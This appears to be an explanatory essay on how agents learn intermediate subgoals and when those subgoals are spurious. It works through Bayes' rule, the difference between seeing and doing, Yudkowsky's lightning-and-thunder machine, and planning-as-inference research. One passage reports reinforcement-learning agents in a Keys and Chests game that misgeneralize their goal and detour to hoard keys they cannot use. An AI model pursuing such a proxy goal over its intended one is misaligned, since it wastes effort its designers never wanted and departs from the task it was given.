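# How agents learn intermediate subgoals from experience, and when those subgoals mislead

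## What a learned subgoal is and when it counts as spurious

A subgoal is an intermediate state that an agent pursues because it expects that state to help it reach a further goal. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program, as long as it chooses its actions to bring about some result. Designers and teachers supply some subgoals. An agent learns others itself when one kind of event has regularly come before something it wants, and it begins to pursue the earlier event as a step towards the later one. This learning is useful, but it can go wrong because an event can repeatedly come before a good result without helping to produce it.

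A new employee wants to get into a storeroom that is usually locked. At first she tries the handle and goes away. After a few weeks she looks for the key before going to the door. In this example, being in the room is her final goal, meaning what she wants for its own sake, and having the key is a subgoal.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for designing the goals of artificial minds, Yudkowsky (2001) calls the final goal a supergoal and defines a subgoal as a state whose desirability depends on its predicted outcome. Others speak of terminal and instrumental values. An agent can pursue a subgoal without thinking of it as one. In Yudkowsky's example, a driver gets into the car by reflex, and would probably think of getting in as a subgoal only if something broke the routine, such as losing the keys.

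### How a subgoal gets its worth

Desirability is the worth an agent assigns to a state, either for its own sake or for what it expects the state to lead to. A subgoal has only the second kind. Suppose that being in the storeroom is worth 100 on some scale, and that with the key in hand the employee gets in 95 times out of 100, because the lock sticks now and then. The key is then worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, and if finding it costs 10 in time and trouble, 85 remains:

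desirability of the subgoal = (chance that it leads to the goal × worth of the goal) − cost

That figure slightly overstates the key's value, since she sometimes gets in without it. If the door is already open on 26 mornings in 100, the key adds only 95 − 26 = 69, or 59 after costs. The choice between acting and not acting depends on this difference. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an event A has a desirability of 23.75 and its absence 8.94, so A is worth 14.81 more than its absence. Another event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 12.29.

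The values of the key and the room do not add up to 195. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that summing instrumental values over a chain of events may count the same good twice.

A subgoal's worth depends on a prediction, so a change of belief can create or destroy a subgoal while the final goal stays fixed. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, so it sets the sponge on fire. A chain of predictions can also fail even when each step normally holds. Buying a key at a hardware shop normally leads to having a key, and having a key normally leads to getting through a door, but some doors can't be opened by any key on the shop's rack. Yudkowsky allows for such cases by saying that desirability usually passes back along a chain but should stop wherever the chain as a whole does not reach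 the goal.

### Why an agent uses subgoals at all

In principle, the employee could do without intermediate goals. She could list every possible sequence of actions, work out how likely each is to end with her in the room, and choose the most likely. Yudkowsky's later essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, on Read the Sequences, describes an idealised decision-maker of this kind. The description links actions directly to outcomes and includes no intermediate goals.

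With ten possible moves at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, too many to search. If the employee knows that the key is ten steps away and the door another ten beyond that, she can solve the two halves separately and consider only 2 × 10¹⁰ sequences, five billion times fewer. Botvinick and Toussaint write in *Planning as inference* that human planners can't exactly evaluate every possible course of action, so they use simplifying strategies. Fast machines face the same limit. Yudkowsky cites the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched by brute force but still scored positions by counting pieces, although pieces matter in chess only as a means of winning. He calls subgoals "cached intermediate states", stored results that save the agent from working everything out again and that it could discard if it had enough computing power.

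Subgoals can make planning easier, but only if they are chosen well. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who plans a trip from work to the post office by way of a familiar café. The walk may be slightly longer, but the route is easier to plan. In a small grid, they found that a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the work of two systematic search methods but made a random walk less efficient, because a random walker often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint.

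The saving also requires a regularity, a pattern in experience in which one kind of event tends to accompany or follow another. "Get the key" is a useful subgoal because the key opens the door whether the employee found it in a drawer, borrowed it or had a locksmith cut it, so she can plan how to get it and how to use it separately. The shortcut fails when it matters how the intermediate state is reached. In the essay on terminal and instrumental values, a driver needs to be inside the car to reach the supermarket, but nobody tears off the door with a steam shovel to get in, even though that would put the driver inside.

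### Learning from a regularity, and Bayes' rule

Besides the key, the employee has noticed that the storeroom door is often open when the corridor light is on. She does not know at first that this is because the caretaker comes in early on some mornings, switches on the light and unlocks the rooms.

Suppose that over 100 mornings, the caretaker comes early on 20, and the light is on for 18 of those. On the other 80 mornings, the light is on 8 times because someone forgot to switch it off. The light is therefore on for 26 mornings, and the caretaker is in early on 18 of them. An employee who knew all this would put the chance of an early caretaker at 20 per cent before looking at the light. After seeing it on, she should put the chance at 18 out of 26, or about 69 per cent.

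That step is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence E should shift the probability of a hypothesis H:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. With the numbers above, it is 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26, again about 69 per cent. The rule amounts to discarding the cases that the evidence excludes and finding what share of the remaining cases fits the hypothesis.

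The door is open on nine in ten of the caretaker's early mornings and on one in ten of the others. These rates are the same whether the light is on or off. On average, the door is then open on 17 of the 26 mornings with the light on (65 per cent) and on 9 of the 74 mornings with the light off (12 per cent). The employee would be right to rely on this strong regularity for prediction. If she sees from the car park that the light is on, it is worth walking up to try the door.

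### Seeing and doing

If she switches on the light herself every morning, the caretaker comes early no more often than before, and the door is open on 26 mornings in 100. The figure is the same if she keeps the light off every morning, so the observed gap between 65 and 12 per cent disappears when she controls the light.

Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, call this the difference between seeing and doing. P(goal | state) is the probability of the goal when the agent only observes a state, and P(goal | do(state)) is its probability when the agent produces that state. In their example, someone who sees a garden sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who has just turned it on cannot. In their mathematics, each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. They represent an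 action by replacing the equation for the variable acted upon with the chosen value. This removes the variable's link to its usual causes (here, the light's link to the caretaker) but keeps its links to its effects.

The caretaker is a common cause, meaning that he produces both the candidate subgoal and the goal. The numbers in the storeroom example come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, where a woman called Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of her days. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and, separately, likely to get a migraine. She gets migraines on 65 per cent of the days when she eats a banana and 12 per cent of the days when she doesn't, so if she goes by what she has seen, she gives up bananas, which she enjoys, to avoid headaches. Yet her risk is 26 per cent whether she makes herself eat them or abstain. *Causal Models* adds that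 if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she will not expect the old correlation to cover her choice, and reasoning from what she has seen will then agree with reasoning from what her choice causes. An agent makes this error only if it applies a frequency it has observed to its own interventions without noticing the difference.

So the "chance that it leads to the goal" in the formula for desirability has to be the doing probability. If we use the seeing probabilities instead, with a penalty of 1 for walking to the switch, turning on the light looks worth about 52 when it is actually worth −1.

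### When a subgoal is spurious

A subgoal is spurious when experience has linked it to a goal, the agent pursues it for that reason, and producing it leaves the goal no more likely than not producing it:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid do(\text{state})) \leq P(\text{goal} \mid do(\text{no state}))$$

The light meets this condition because the probability of reaching the goal is 26 per cent with or without it. The key does not, because the probability is 95 per cent with it and 26 per cent without it. Yudkowsky likewise requires that a world with the subgoal be more likely to lead to the goal than a world without it, and says that mere association is not enough. His example is a machine that has observed lightning and flashes a screen to try to produce thunder. The probabilities in the definition describe the world, not the agent's beliefs about it. An employee may be sure that the light switch helps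 and be wrong, and the key does not become spurious because the lock jams one morning.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, give the comparison a more exact form. They study programs that learn by trial and reward and that set themselves subgoals on the way. Once a program can reliably achieve a subgoal, they argue, achieving it counts as an intervention, a case of doing. They then define the expected causal effect of a set of subgoals A on the final goal as

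$$E[X_n \mid do(X_A = 1),\, do(X_B = 0)] - E[X_n \mid do(X_A = 0),\, do(X_B = 0)]$$

where $X_n$ is 1 if the program has reached the final goal after a fixed number of steps and 0 otherwise, and B is a set of other subgoals held unachieved. If the result is zero or less, A is spurious under those conditions.

Whether a subgoal is spurious depends on the goal, the stretch of time and the circumstances. The corridor light is spurious as a subgoal for getting into the storeroom, but useful for not tripping over the mop. Circumstances matter when a goal has several requirements. In the paper's example, a craftsman needs both wood and stone to make a pickaxe, but getting wood has no effect if B contains the stone. Similarly, if the storeroom has two locks, one key has no effect until the other is available.

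Two other faults resemble spuriousness. A subgoal may work but be inefficient. If a locksmith would charge the equivalent of 120 to cut a new key that adds only 69, the employee loses by paying, even though the key opens the door. A subgoal may also work but harm something else that matters, as when she takes the only key from a colleague who needs it to lock up. She is right that the key opens the door, but she has failed to account for her colleague's need.

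In a computer game called Keys and Chests, the same subgoal can be inefficient at one point and spurious soon after. An agent moves through a maze and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses a similar game and finds that an agent that values keys for their own sake will usually make long detours for them when keys outnumber chests, which delays opening the chests. A detour for a key that the agent will later use is inefficient. Once the agent has enough keys for all the remaining chests,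 another key doesn't make it more likely to open any of them, so the subgoal "get another key" becomes spurious, even though it was useful earlier.

### Four views and three questions

Writers on learned subgoals disagree about what kind of thing a subgoal is. The disagreement becomes clear if the employee hears that someone has emptied the storeroom, and she therefore no longer has a reason to go in.

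Yudkowsky treats a subgoal as a belief about causes. Wanting a key, for example, consists of wanting to be in a room and believing that the key leads there, so the key loses its value if the room does. Correa and colleagues treat a subgoal as a good place to divide a route, which reduces the computation needed for planning, so it has no use when there is no route to plan. A related method, planning as inference, chooses actions by assuming that the goal is reached and inferring which actions would best explain it.

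Another tradition places subgoals within schemas, which are learned, reusable structures that record what tends to follow what. In Gary Drescher's *Made-Up Minds* (1991), a schema consists of a context, an action and a result. The employee keeps her schema for keys and locks after the storeroom is empty, and she can form a subgoal from it again at the next locked door. On the remaining view, derived goals become motives of their own, so the employee might go on wanting the key after her reason for wanting it has gone. *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes the original goals imposed on a system from the derivative goals the system produces from them.

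These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the regularity behind the subgoal is causal, and how an agent that has mostly observed rather than acted could find out. The second is whether the agent can reach the subgoal from its current state, and whether reaching it would still help. The third is whether failure corrects the error. An employee who has switched on the light ten mornings in a row and found the door locked on most of them has good evidence against her habit, but she will drop it only if that evidence affects whatever keeps the habit going.

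## The view that a subgoal is a belief about causes

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky set out to design an artificial mind that has final goals, makes decisions and holds beliefs. It keeps no separate store of subgoals, because each subgoal is only a belief about what leads to what. If this mind wanted a key to open a storeroom, it would stop wanting the key as soon as it learned that the storeroom was empty.

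In what Yudkowsky calls a cleanly causal goal system, an event's desirability is its "leads-to-supergoal-ness", its tendency to bring about the final goal. Each event gets its desirability from the events it is predicted to lead to. In his example, event A gets part of its desirability from a further event. When he lowers the value of that further event, A's advantage over its absence drops from 14.81 to 10.06. The desirability of an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A also drops, from 12.29 to 8.35, although that chance has not changed.

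Yudkowsky wanted subgoals to be this easy to discard because he was designing a machine with one final goal, to benefit people, which he called Friendliness. Every other aim was to matter only as a means to that goal. Programmers who want the machine to work hard at improving itself might be tempted to make self-improvement a final goal too, but he rejects that as a hack. They want self-improvement because a more capable machine could do people more good, so the machine should pursue it for the same reason. The machine would then have no motive to pursue an aim that did not serve Friendliness, so Friendliness would never have to outweigh such an aim.

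If a subgoal is a belief, a programmer can give the machine a subgoal by telling it a fact. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmer says "curiosity leads to discoveries", which the machine initially gives a 10 per cent chance of being true. Out of 100,000 imaginable cases, then, the remark is true in 10,000, and the programmer makes it in 9,000 of those. It is false in the other 90,000, and the programmer makes it by mistake in only 9. After hearing the remark, the machine should put the chance that it is true at 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9 per cent, and start being curious. The remark is strong evidence because the programmer would be far less likely to make it if it were false. This can hold even if the programmer rarely says anything.

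### The machine that wants a loud noise

Learning from experience is harder, because the agent isn't told what causes what. Yudkowsky imagines a machine alone at night in a room with unshuttered windows. It has a camera, a microphone and control of a monitor near the camera. It can reason, but it registers only how much red, green and blue light reaches the camera and how loud the room is. Its goal is a loud noise.

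After a thunderstorm, the machine finds three patterns in its records. A swell in volume often follows a spike in brightness by one to thirty seconds. The spikes that come before swells have a characteristic mix of colours. The brighter the spike, the sooner and larger the swell. The machine already knows that it can produce a similar but weaker spike by changing what the monitor shows, so it considers flashing the monitor.

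It gives 80 per cent to the hypothesis that spikes cause swells. If that hypothesis is true, it expects 95 spikes in 100 to produce one. With a loud noise worth 100, the flash is worth

$$0.80 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 76$$

and 75 remains after a cost of 1 for flashing the monitor.

The machine should subtract what it would get by doing nothing, as with the storeroom door, which was sometimes open anyway. Yudkowsky allows a 1 per cent chance that real lightning strikes at the right moment, so doing nothing is worth 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.95. The same chance applies when the machine flashes the monitor in the 20 per cent of cases where the hypothesis is false. That adds 0.19 and brings the payoff of flashing to 76.19. The net advantage of flashing is 76.19 − 0.95 − 1 = 74.24, so the machine flashes the monitor.

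Thunder is no more likely with the flash than without it, so the subgoal is spurious. Unlike Cheryl with her bananas, however, the machine has taken account of the difference between seeing and doing. Yudkowsky writes in a footnote that observations of the storm have already confirmed what outside flashes predict, and that the open question is whether flashes made by the machine will have the same value. Its error was to assign a probability of 80 per cent to the wrong answer.

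### What a night of watching leaves open

Yudkowsky describes the patterns in the storm as very strong cues for causation. The spike comes before the swell, the two are close together in time, and large spikes go with large swells. A person looking for causes would check for the same patterns.

Someone who believed that a hidden third thing caused both lightning and thunder would have predicted the same order, delays and match in strength as someone who believed that lightning causes thunder. An electrical discharge produces both the light and the sound. The light arrives first because it travels faster, and a nearby discharge looks brighter and is heard sooner and louder.

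Under Bayes' rule, an observation that two hypotheses predict equally well does not change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that before the storm the machine assigns 40 per cent to "flashes cause noise", 10 per cent to "something else causes both" and 50 per cent to "they have nothing to do with each other" (the figures are illustrative, not Yudkowsky's). The storm rules out the third hypothesis, and the other two rise in proportion to 80 and 20 per cent. The ratio between them is still four to one, and a hundred more storms would not change it.

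The machine has correctly learned that flashes and noise belong together, and this is enough to make flashing look worth 76. It would have recorded the same patterns in thunder whichever explanation of the link was true, so its preference for the wrong one did not come from the storm. Yudkowsky does not derive the 80 per cent. He needs some such figure for the example, and an agent that favours "A causes B" whenever B reliably follows A would supply it. The programmer's remark about curiosity, by contrast, was persuasive because the machine would rarely have heard it if it were false.

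A more capable machine might have used the colour of the flashes as evidence that they may not cause the noise. If only flashes of a certain colour come before noise, then brightness alone is not enough, and the colour could be a sign of something that produces both the flash and the noise. But light of that colour might also cause the noise. To learn more, the machine has to make a flash itself and listen.

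### Two silent flashes

The monitor flashes and the camera picks up the expected spike, but no noise follows. Yudkowsky asks whether the machine will keep flashing forever, losing 1 each time for a gain it still estimates at 76, and whether it needs some built-in equivalent of pain or frustration to make it stop.

His answer is that Bayes' rule is enough. Take 100 possible worlds in which the machine has flashed the monitor. In 76 of them, the hypothesis that flashes cause noise is true and a noise follows. In 4 it is true but the flash is one of the rare ones that fail, and in 20 it is false and nothing follows. Silence leaves only the 4 and the 20, so the chance that the hypothesis is true is now 4 in 24, or about 17 per cent. The machine now expects to gain less from another flash, but still something, so it tries again. A second silence lowers the chance to 1 per cent.

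| | Chance that flashes cause noise | Net gain expected from another flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 80% | 74.24 |
| After one silent flash | 16.7% | 14.68 |
| After two silent flashes | 0.99% | −0.07 |

The fall is so steep because each silent flash multiplies the odds by 0.05. Silence has a 5 per cent chance if flashes cause noise and is certain if they don't. The machine starts with odds of 4 to 1 that flashes cause noise, and these drop to 0.2 after one silent flash and 0.01 after two.

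The machine stops by a narrow margin. Another flash is worthwhile only if the probability of the hypothesis is above 1.06 per cent, and it is now 0.99 per cent. If the noise had been worth 108 instead of 100, the machine would have flashed a third time. A third silence would have lowered the probability to 0.05 per cent, and the machine would then have stopped even with the noise worth 108.

The machine drops the subgoal by revising a belief about light and sound. The subgoal was only that belief combined with the goal of making noise, so it disappears with the belief. If a broader theory had led the machine to expect the flash to work, the silence is also evidence against that theory and for any theory that predicted silence. Yudkowsky reports that he looked online and in an encyclopedia of cognitive science for an earlier statement that a failed action disconfirms the belief linking it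 to its goal. He found none, doubted that the idea could be new, and asked readers for better search terms.

### The agent that grows fond of flashes

Yudkowsky contrasts this machine with an associative goal system, in which desirability spreads along links of similarity instead of predictions, and then stays. If such an agent wants noise and observes lightning along with thunder, it acquires what he calls a "fondness" for flashes without forming any hypothesis about causes. It then keeps flashing the monitor without registering that no noise comes.

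If both agents have the same figures and can each flash up to a thousand times, the causal agent spends 2 and stops. The associative agent spends 1,000 and gains nothing apart from any real thunder. By its own standard it has done well, because it had come to like the flashes themselves.

LessWrong's *terminal vs instrumental*, a later wiki article, describes the difference using a web of causally linked events. In this web, instrumental value is a nonlocal property of an event because it depends on the event's real or expected future. The camera records much the same spike from a bolt of lightning as from the monitor, but only making a bolt would cause thunder. An agent that likes the spike itself doesn't take this difference into account.

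Yudkowsky's two agents differ in two ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. One passes value along believed causes and drops inherited value when the grounds for it are gone, while the other passes value along associations and keeps it. But an associative agent could also lose inherited value. If it starts by valuing a flash at 95 and that value fades by a tenth with every silent trial, the value falls below the cost of a flash after 44 such trials, and the agent stops. It takes longer to stop than the causal agent, which needs two trials, but it doesn't continue forever like Yudkowsky's associative agent.

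How the fading works matters a great deal, though. Suppose instead that the agent tallies how often noise follows a flash, and has seen 200 bolts of lightning, 190 of them followed by thunder. If it adds its own flashes to the same tally, the success rate stays above 1 per cent until it has flashed in silence about 18,800 times. The agent keeps flashing because of the lightning it has seen, which isn't evidence about the monitor. The causal agent stops after two flashes because it treats whether its own flashes work as a separate question, for which the lightning provides no further evidence. This is the best argument for the causal design, and it concerns what the agent counts as evidence more than what desirability is.

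The causal agent can also fail in the same way as the associative agent. If it stores the figure of 76 and does not recalculate when its belief changes, it will keep flashing for a reason it no longer holds. To prevent this, Yudkowsky suggests that a machine on fast hardware could recheck the whole path from action to final goal before any major action. This would also guard against some cases of "subgoal stomp", where a subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve. Where updates still arrive late, he wants the machine to treat the delay as a malfunction, so that it works to reduce it.

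### When the correction would be slow or fail

The quick recovery in the lightning example depends on how Yudkowsky set it up. The machine starts by assigning a 20 per cent probability to a third thing causing both the flash and the noise, so when silence makes another explanation less likely, probability can shift to this one.

A machine that gave "flashes cause noise" a probability of 100 per cent could never lose confidence in it. It would treat every silence as one of the 5 failures in 100 that the hypothesis allows. Even after ten silences in a row, which would have a chance of about one in ten trillion under that hypothesis, it would still expect a profit from the eleventh flash. Giving the rival hypothesis even a tiny probability prevents this. With 99 per cent confidence at the start, the machine stops after four silent flashes, and with a doubt of one in a million it stops after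 seven.

That could easily happen here, because the true cause is an electrical discharge and this machine measures only light and sound. It has to consider a kind of cause it has never observed and can't describe. Yudkowsky grants it "general reasoning capability" without explaining further. Bill Hibbard objected to this sort of gap in his *SIAI critique*, a response to guidelines based on *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that effective learning from reward requires simulation models of the world, and that an analysis of safe AI must rest on an adequate model of intelligence. The lightning example partly supports him, since Bayes' rule decides between the two hypotheses in two steps but doesn't generate them.

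The machine must also be able to tell that it has failed. Thunder can lag behind lightning, so one second of silence doesn't prove that it failed, and Yudkowsky adds a rule that the absence of a loud noise within 20 seconds counts as failure. Without such a deadline, the machine could wait indefinitely, treating the noise as late. It has also learned that weaker flashes bring quieter swells, and its monitor is much weaker than lightning, so it might conclude that the flash had worked but the noise was too faint for the microphone.

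A false success would do more harm than a missed failure. Suppose real thunder happens to follow the second flash and the machine attributes it to the flash. A noise is about 100 times as likely if flashes work as it is by coincidence, so the probability of the hypothesis rises from 17 per cent to about 95. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by assuming that the machine would recognise a real bolt by its extra brightness. If the agent can't tell when a success is a coincidence, it can become superstitious even if it reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, until further flashes without thunder weaken the belief.

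Finally, the hypothesis has to predict a high success rate. Yudkowsky notes that a higher predicted success rate makes an action more attractive but also lets failures disprove the hypothesis faster. Two silent trials are nearly enough to disprove "Flashes cause noise 95 times in 100". Ignoring coincidental lightning, if the machine had started with the same 80 per cent confidence that flashes work half the time, it would have needed eight silent trials to give up. At one time in ten, it would have needed 35. Yudkowsky uses this effect to make a machine persist with curiosity through long runs of failure, but it also makes a spurious subgoal with a low predicted success rate slow to disprove.

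### Claims without proofs

Yudkowsky also thought that this way of learning was consistent under reflection, meaning that an agent deciding whether to try something once would make the same decision if it also counted the resources it might use on later attempts. He wrote that he couldn't be bothered to prove this, and offered to name in the text anyone who proved or disproved it.

The claim holds only if the agent wants the noise just once. In that case, each failure makes the next attempt less promising, so if the first attempt isn't worth making on its own, the later ones can't change that. Suppose instead that the machine will want noise again. After two silences, a third flash has an expected gain of −0.07, so the machine stops. But if the third flash worked, the machine would learn that flashes cause noise and could flash again the next time it wanted one, for a gain of about 93. The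 chance of that is a little under 1 per cent, which adds about 0.88 to the third flash's expected gain. The total is about 0.8, so the machine should try it. An agent that judges each attempt in isolation therefore gives up slightly too early on things it could use many times.

Yudkowsky ends his discussion of causal goal systems with what he calls strong claims, offered as a challenge. He says that a causal system with Friendliness as its top goal produces many useful behaviours, and avoids harmful ones, without the special effort an associative system would need. He also says that it can reproduce any feature of an associative system and never needs significantly more computation. In a footnote, he specifies that it is never more than 1 per cent slower.

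The lightning example gives the claim about useful behaviour some support, because the causal agent plainly does better there. The claim about features is harder to assess, because a programmer can reproduce any habit of an associative agent by installing the belief that the habit leads to the final goal. Yudkowsky allows this as a last resort. If the programmers can't work out an honest chain of reasons for a behaviour they want, they can affirm that it eventually leads to Friendliness. But he also insists that such statements be true. If programmers label things 99 per cent certain and one in five turns out to be wrong, the machine will learn to treat that label as meaning 80 per cent. A causal system can therefore reproduce a drive that persists against the evidence only by holding a belief that evidence barely affects, which gives up some of what made the design attractive.

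His only argument for the claim about speed is that rechecking goals takes little time on fast hardware. Just before making the claim, he concedes that keeping every subgoal up to date might be computationally intractable, in which case the machine could use approximations. Forming the causal beliefs may take more computation than rechecking the goals. An associative agent that tracks five kinds of event has ten pairs to score, whereas one that learns causes faces 29,281 ways those five could influence one another without loops, before it considers any hidden causes. A good agent won't need to examine them all, but nobody has shown that the extra work can be kept to 1 per cent.

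### What Yudkowsky later said about the document

*Creating Friendly AI* is dated 15 June 2001. On his homepage, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." A forum user, Tiiba, quoted an earlier version of the page, where Yudkowsky had called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete".

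His more specific remarks concern other parts of the theory and do not identify a mistake in the lightning example. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced his account of what a Friendly machine should aim at. He wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right on the first try, "not even close". He also explained that he had known the mathematics at the time but not the standard names, and had made up silly ones. This fits the 2001 text, which uses "desirability" for what decision theorists call expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates a larger change of mind to late 2002, when he saw that his early plans for building AI could have been lethal and that he was not ready to write code.

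In the forum thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, other readers disagreed about whether the document was still worth reading. One accepted that it was obsolete but knew people at the institute that published it who thought it made important points found nowhere else. Another said that the 2004 paper had largely superseded it.

Yudkowsky continued to defend the separation of means from ends. In his later essay on Read the Sequences, he imagines a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish, and who is asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she must have valued the feeling of importance she attached to her choice. Yudkowsky answers with a mock error message from a program that cannot convert expected utility into utility. The mother's choice was worth making because of what it would do for her son, which does not mean she also wanted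 the choice for its own sake. Similarly, the 76 that the machine assigns to flashing its monitor is a forecast about noise, and the machine does not come to value light itself.

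## The view that a subgoal is a waypoint that makes planning cheaper

Yudkowsky's machine had only one action to consider, flashing its monitor, and the hard part was finding out whether it worked. An agent that knows exactly what each of its actions does can still get stuck, because a distant goal leaves it too many sequences of actions to compare. Correa and colleagues propose dividing the route at a waypoint.

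A waypoint of this kind can help people, who have limited time to think, even if it causes nothing. In their example of the walk to the post office, the familiar café looks like a spurious subgoal because other streets also lead there. But suppose the walker finds a workable route nine times in ten when she plans by way of the café, and six times in ten when she plans the trip in one piece. Planning by way of the café then raises her chance of arriving by 30 percentage points. It would add nothing for a planner with unlimited time, who would find a route either way. On this view, whether a state is useful as a subgoal can depend on how much time the agent has to plan, even when the goal and the town are the same.

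*A space of goals*, a paper on agents with limited information, argues that intermediate goals reduce the information an agent needs for each leg of a route. It uses the example of aiming off, a technique in which mountaineers head for a waypoint to one side of their destination. In fog, a walker who heads straight for a footbridge may reach the stream and not know whether the bridge is to her left or right. If she aims well to the left of it, she walks further, but she knows to turn right at the stream and can follow the bank to the bridge.

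### Planning by assuming success

Planning as inference uses Bayes' rule to choose actions. Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, compare it to sight. A scene produces an image in the eye, and the brain can infer the scene from the image if it has a model of how scenes produce images. They propose that the brain chooses actions in the same way, by working back from a reward to the actions that would explain it.

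The agent first needs a model that lists its possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each state. To plan several steps ahead, the agent chains copies of this one-step model and adds a variable for the total reward. It then fills in its present state, which it knows, and the total reward, which it only assumes, and infers which actions best explain that reward.

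Suppose the employee from the storeroom example considers two plans, fetching the key first or going straight to the door, and starts with no preference between them. The door opens 95 times in 100 under the first plan and 26 times in 100 under the second. If she assumes that she got in, the probability that she fetched the key is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.26} \approx 0.79$$

Having the key halfway through the plan is now likely, although nobody told her to aim for it. If she repeats the inference starting from 79 per cent, the figure rises to 93 per cent and then to 98, so each repetition brings her closer to a definite choice.

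Assuming success also raises the probability of events that don't help her. The corridor light was on 65 per cent of the time when the door was open without the key, compared with 26 per cent of all mornings. A planner that adopted every likely intermediate state as a subgoal would switch on the light. Solway and Botvinick's procedure infers actions instead, and assuming success doesn't make flipping the switch more likely, provided the model correctly records what flipping the switch does.

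Solway and Botvinick support their account with experiments on animals. In one, rats received sucrose for pressing a right lever and then a left one, and polycose, another carbohydrate, for the reverse order. After they ate their fill of one food, they tended to press in the order that produced the other. In an older experiment, rats explored a maze without food. Once they found food at the exit, they immediately entered fewer blind alleys. Rats also perform an action less often when the food starts to arrive whatever they do, just as the employee would stop fetching the key if the door were always open.

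These animals combined what they knew about the results of their actions with how much they valued those results. But any method that searches a model of the world would produce the same behaviour, so the experiments are evidence for planning in general more than for planning by inference.

### Subgoals that shorten the description

So far the agent plans the whole route at once. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2015), in *Divide et impera*, added a way to divide the route. They start from Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and propose that a good subgoal lets an agent plan and control its behaviour with less information. An agent should therefore prefer subgoals that split a problem into parts with short descriptions.

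The same researchers set out the mathematics in a second study. Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016), in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, define a policy as a rule that gives one action for every state. If an agent starts in state $s_i$, follows policy $\pi_j$ and arrives in state $s_k$, the instructions it followed form a program, and they can write this program as a string of binary digits. The probability that state $s_k$ is a useful subgoal (SG), before the agent considers any particular goal, is then

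$$P(SG = s_k) \propto \sum_i \sum_j 2^{-|p_{s_k}(s_i,\,\pi_j)|}$$

where $|p_{s_k}(s_i, \pi_j)|$ is the length of the program. A program of three digits contributes 1/8 to the sum, one of ten digits contributes 1/1,024, and one that never arrives contributes nothing. A state therefore scores well if the agent can reach it from many places by many short routes.

This prior doesn't depend on the goal, so the agent can calculate it once for an environment and reuse it for every task there. If the employee learned that the storeroom was empty, she would drop her plan but keep her sense of which places in the building make good stopping points. Schema-based active inference, a related approach, stores this kind of learned structure in schemata.

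The calculation takes a lot of computing, though. A small puzzle with 27 states has about 2.3 trillion policies, but the researchers had found earlier that a sample of 100,000 was enough to show which states score highest. They also describe an exact method that lists every route between two states, and they say its running time grows only in proportion to the number of states and moves. That is enough time to visit each state once, but the number of distinct routes can grow exponentially, so the exact method may be impractical in a large environment. With either method, the agent does a lot of work in advance, which is worthwhile only if it then solves many problems in the same environment.

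Older problem-solving programs worked backwards from the goal: the door is locked, so get the key, and the key is in a drawer, so open the drawer. Donnarumma and colleagues cite experiments on people, monkeys and rodents that suggest living things also search forwards from where they are. Their method does this in the following steps, all of which happen in the agent's imagination:

1. The agent takes the prior for every state and raises the goal above all the others.
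2. It draws a first subgoal from this distribution. It then draws policies at random and keeps the one that reaches the subgoal in the fewest moves.
3. It moves along that route. On arriving at the subgoal, it assumes that it will reach the final goal, draws new candidates and keeps the one with the highest value of P(goal | candidate) × P(candidate | current subgoal). Both factors are large when the programs are short.
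4. It sets the prior of each state it has visited to zero, so that it doesn't choose that state again.
5. A hundred of these searches run side by side. Once 30 per cent of them have reached the goal, they vote for the sequences of subgoals they used, and the popular subgoals become more likely in the next round. The agent acts when one sequence has a score of at least 0.8, or takes the leader after ten rounds.

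Maisto and colleagues tested their 2015 version on the four-rooms task, a standard test in which an agent must navigate a grid of four connected rooms. Their version needed fewer inference steps than a procedure without subgoals, and it found more compact programs for controlling the agent's movements. The two procedures were otherwise alike, so the comparison isolates the effect of subgoals.

They also argue that their method explains how neurons behave in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that are planning. In *Representation of Immediate and Final Behavioral Goals in the Monkey Prefrontal Cortex*, researchers recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex while monkeys prepared to move a cursor through a maze step by step. The recordings reflected both the immediate goal and the final one, as one would expect if the monkeys kept a waypoint and a destination in mind together. But a monkey that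 had picked its next position out of habit could produce similar activity, so the recordings don't show how the monkeys chose the waypoint.

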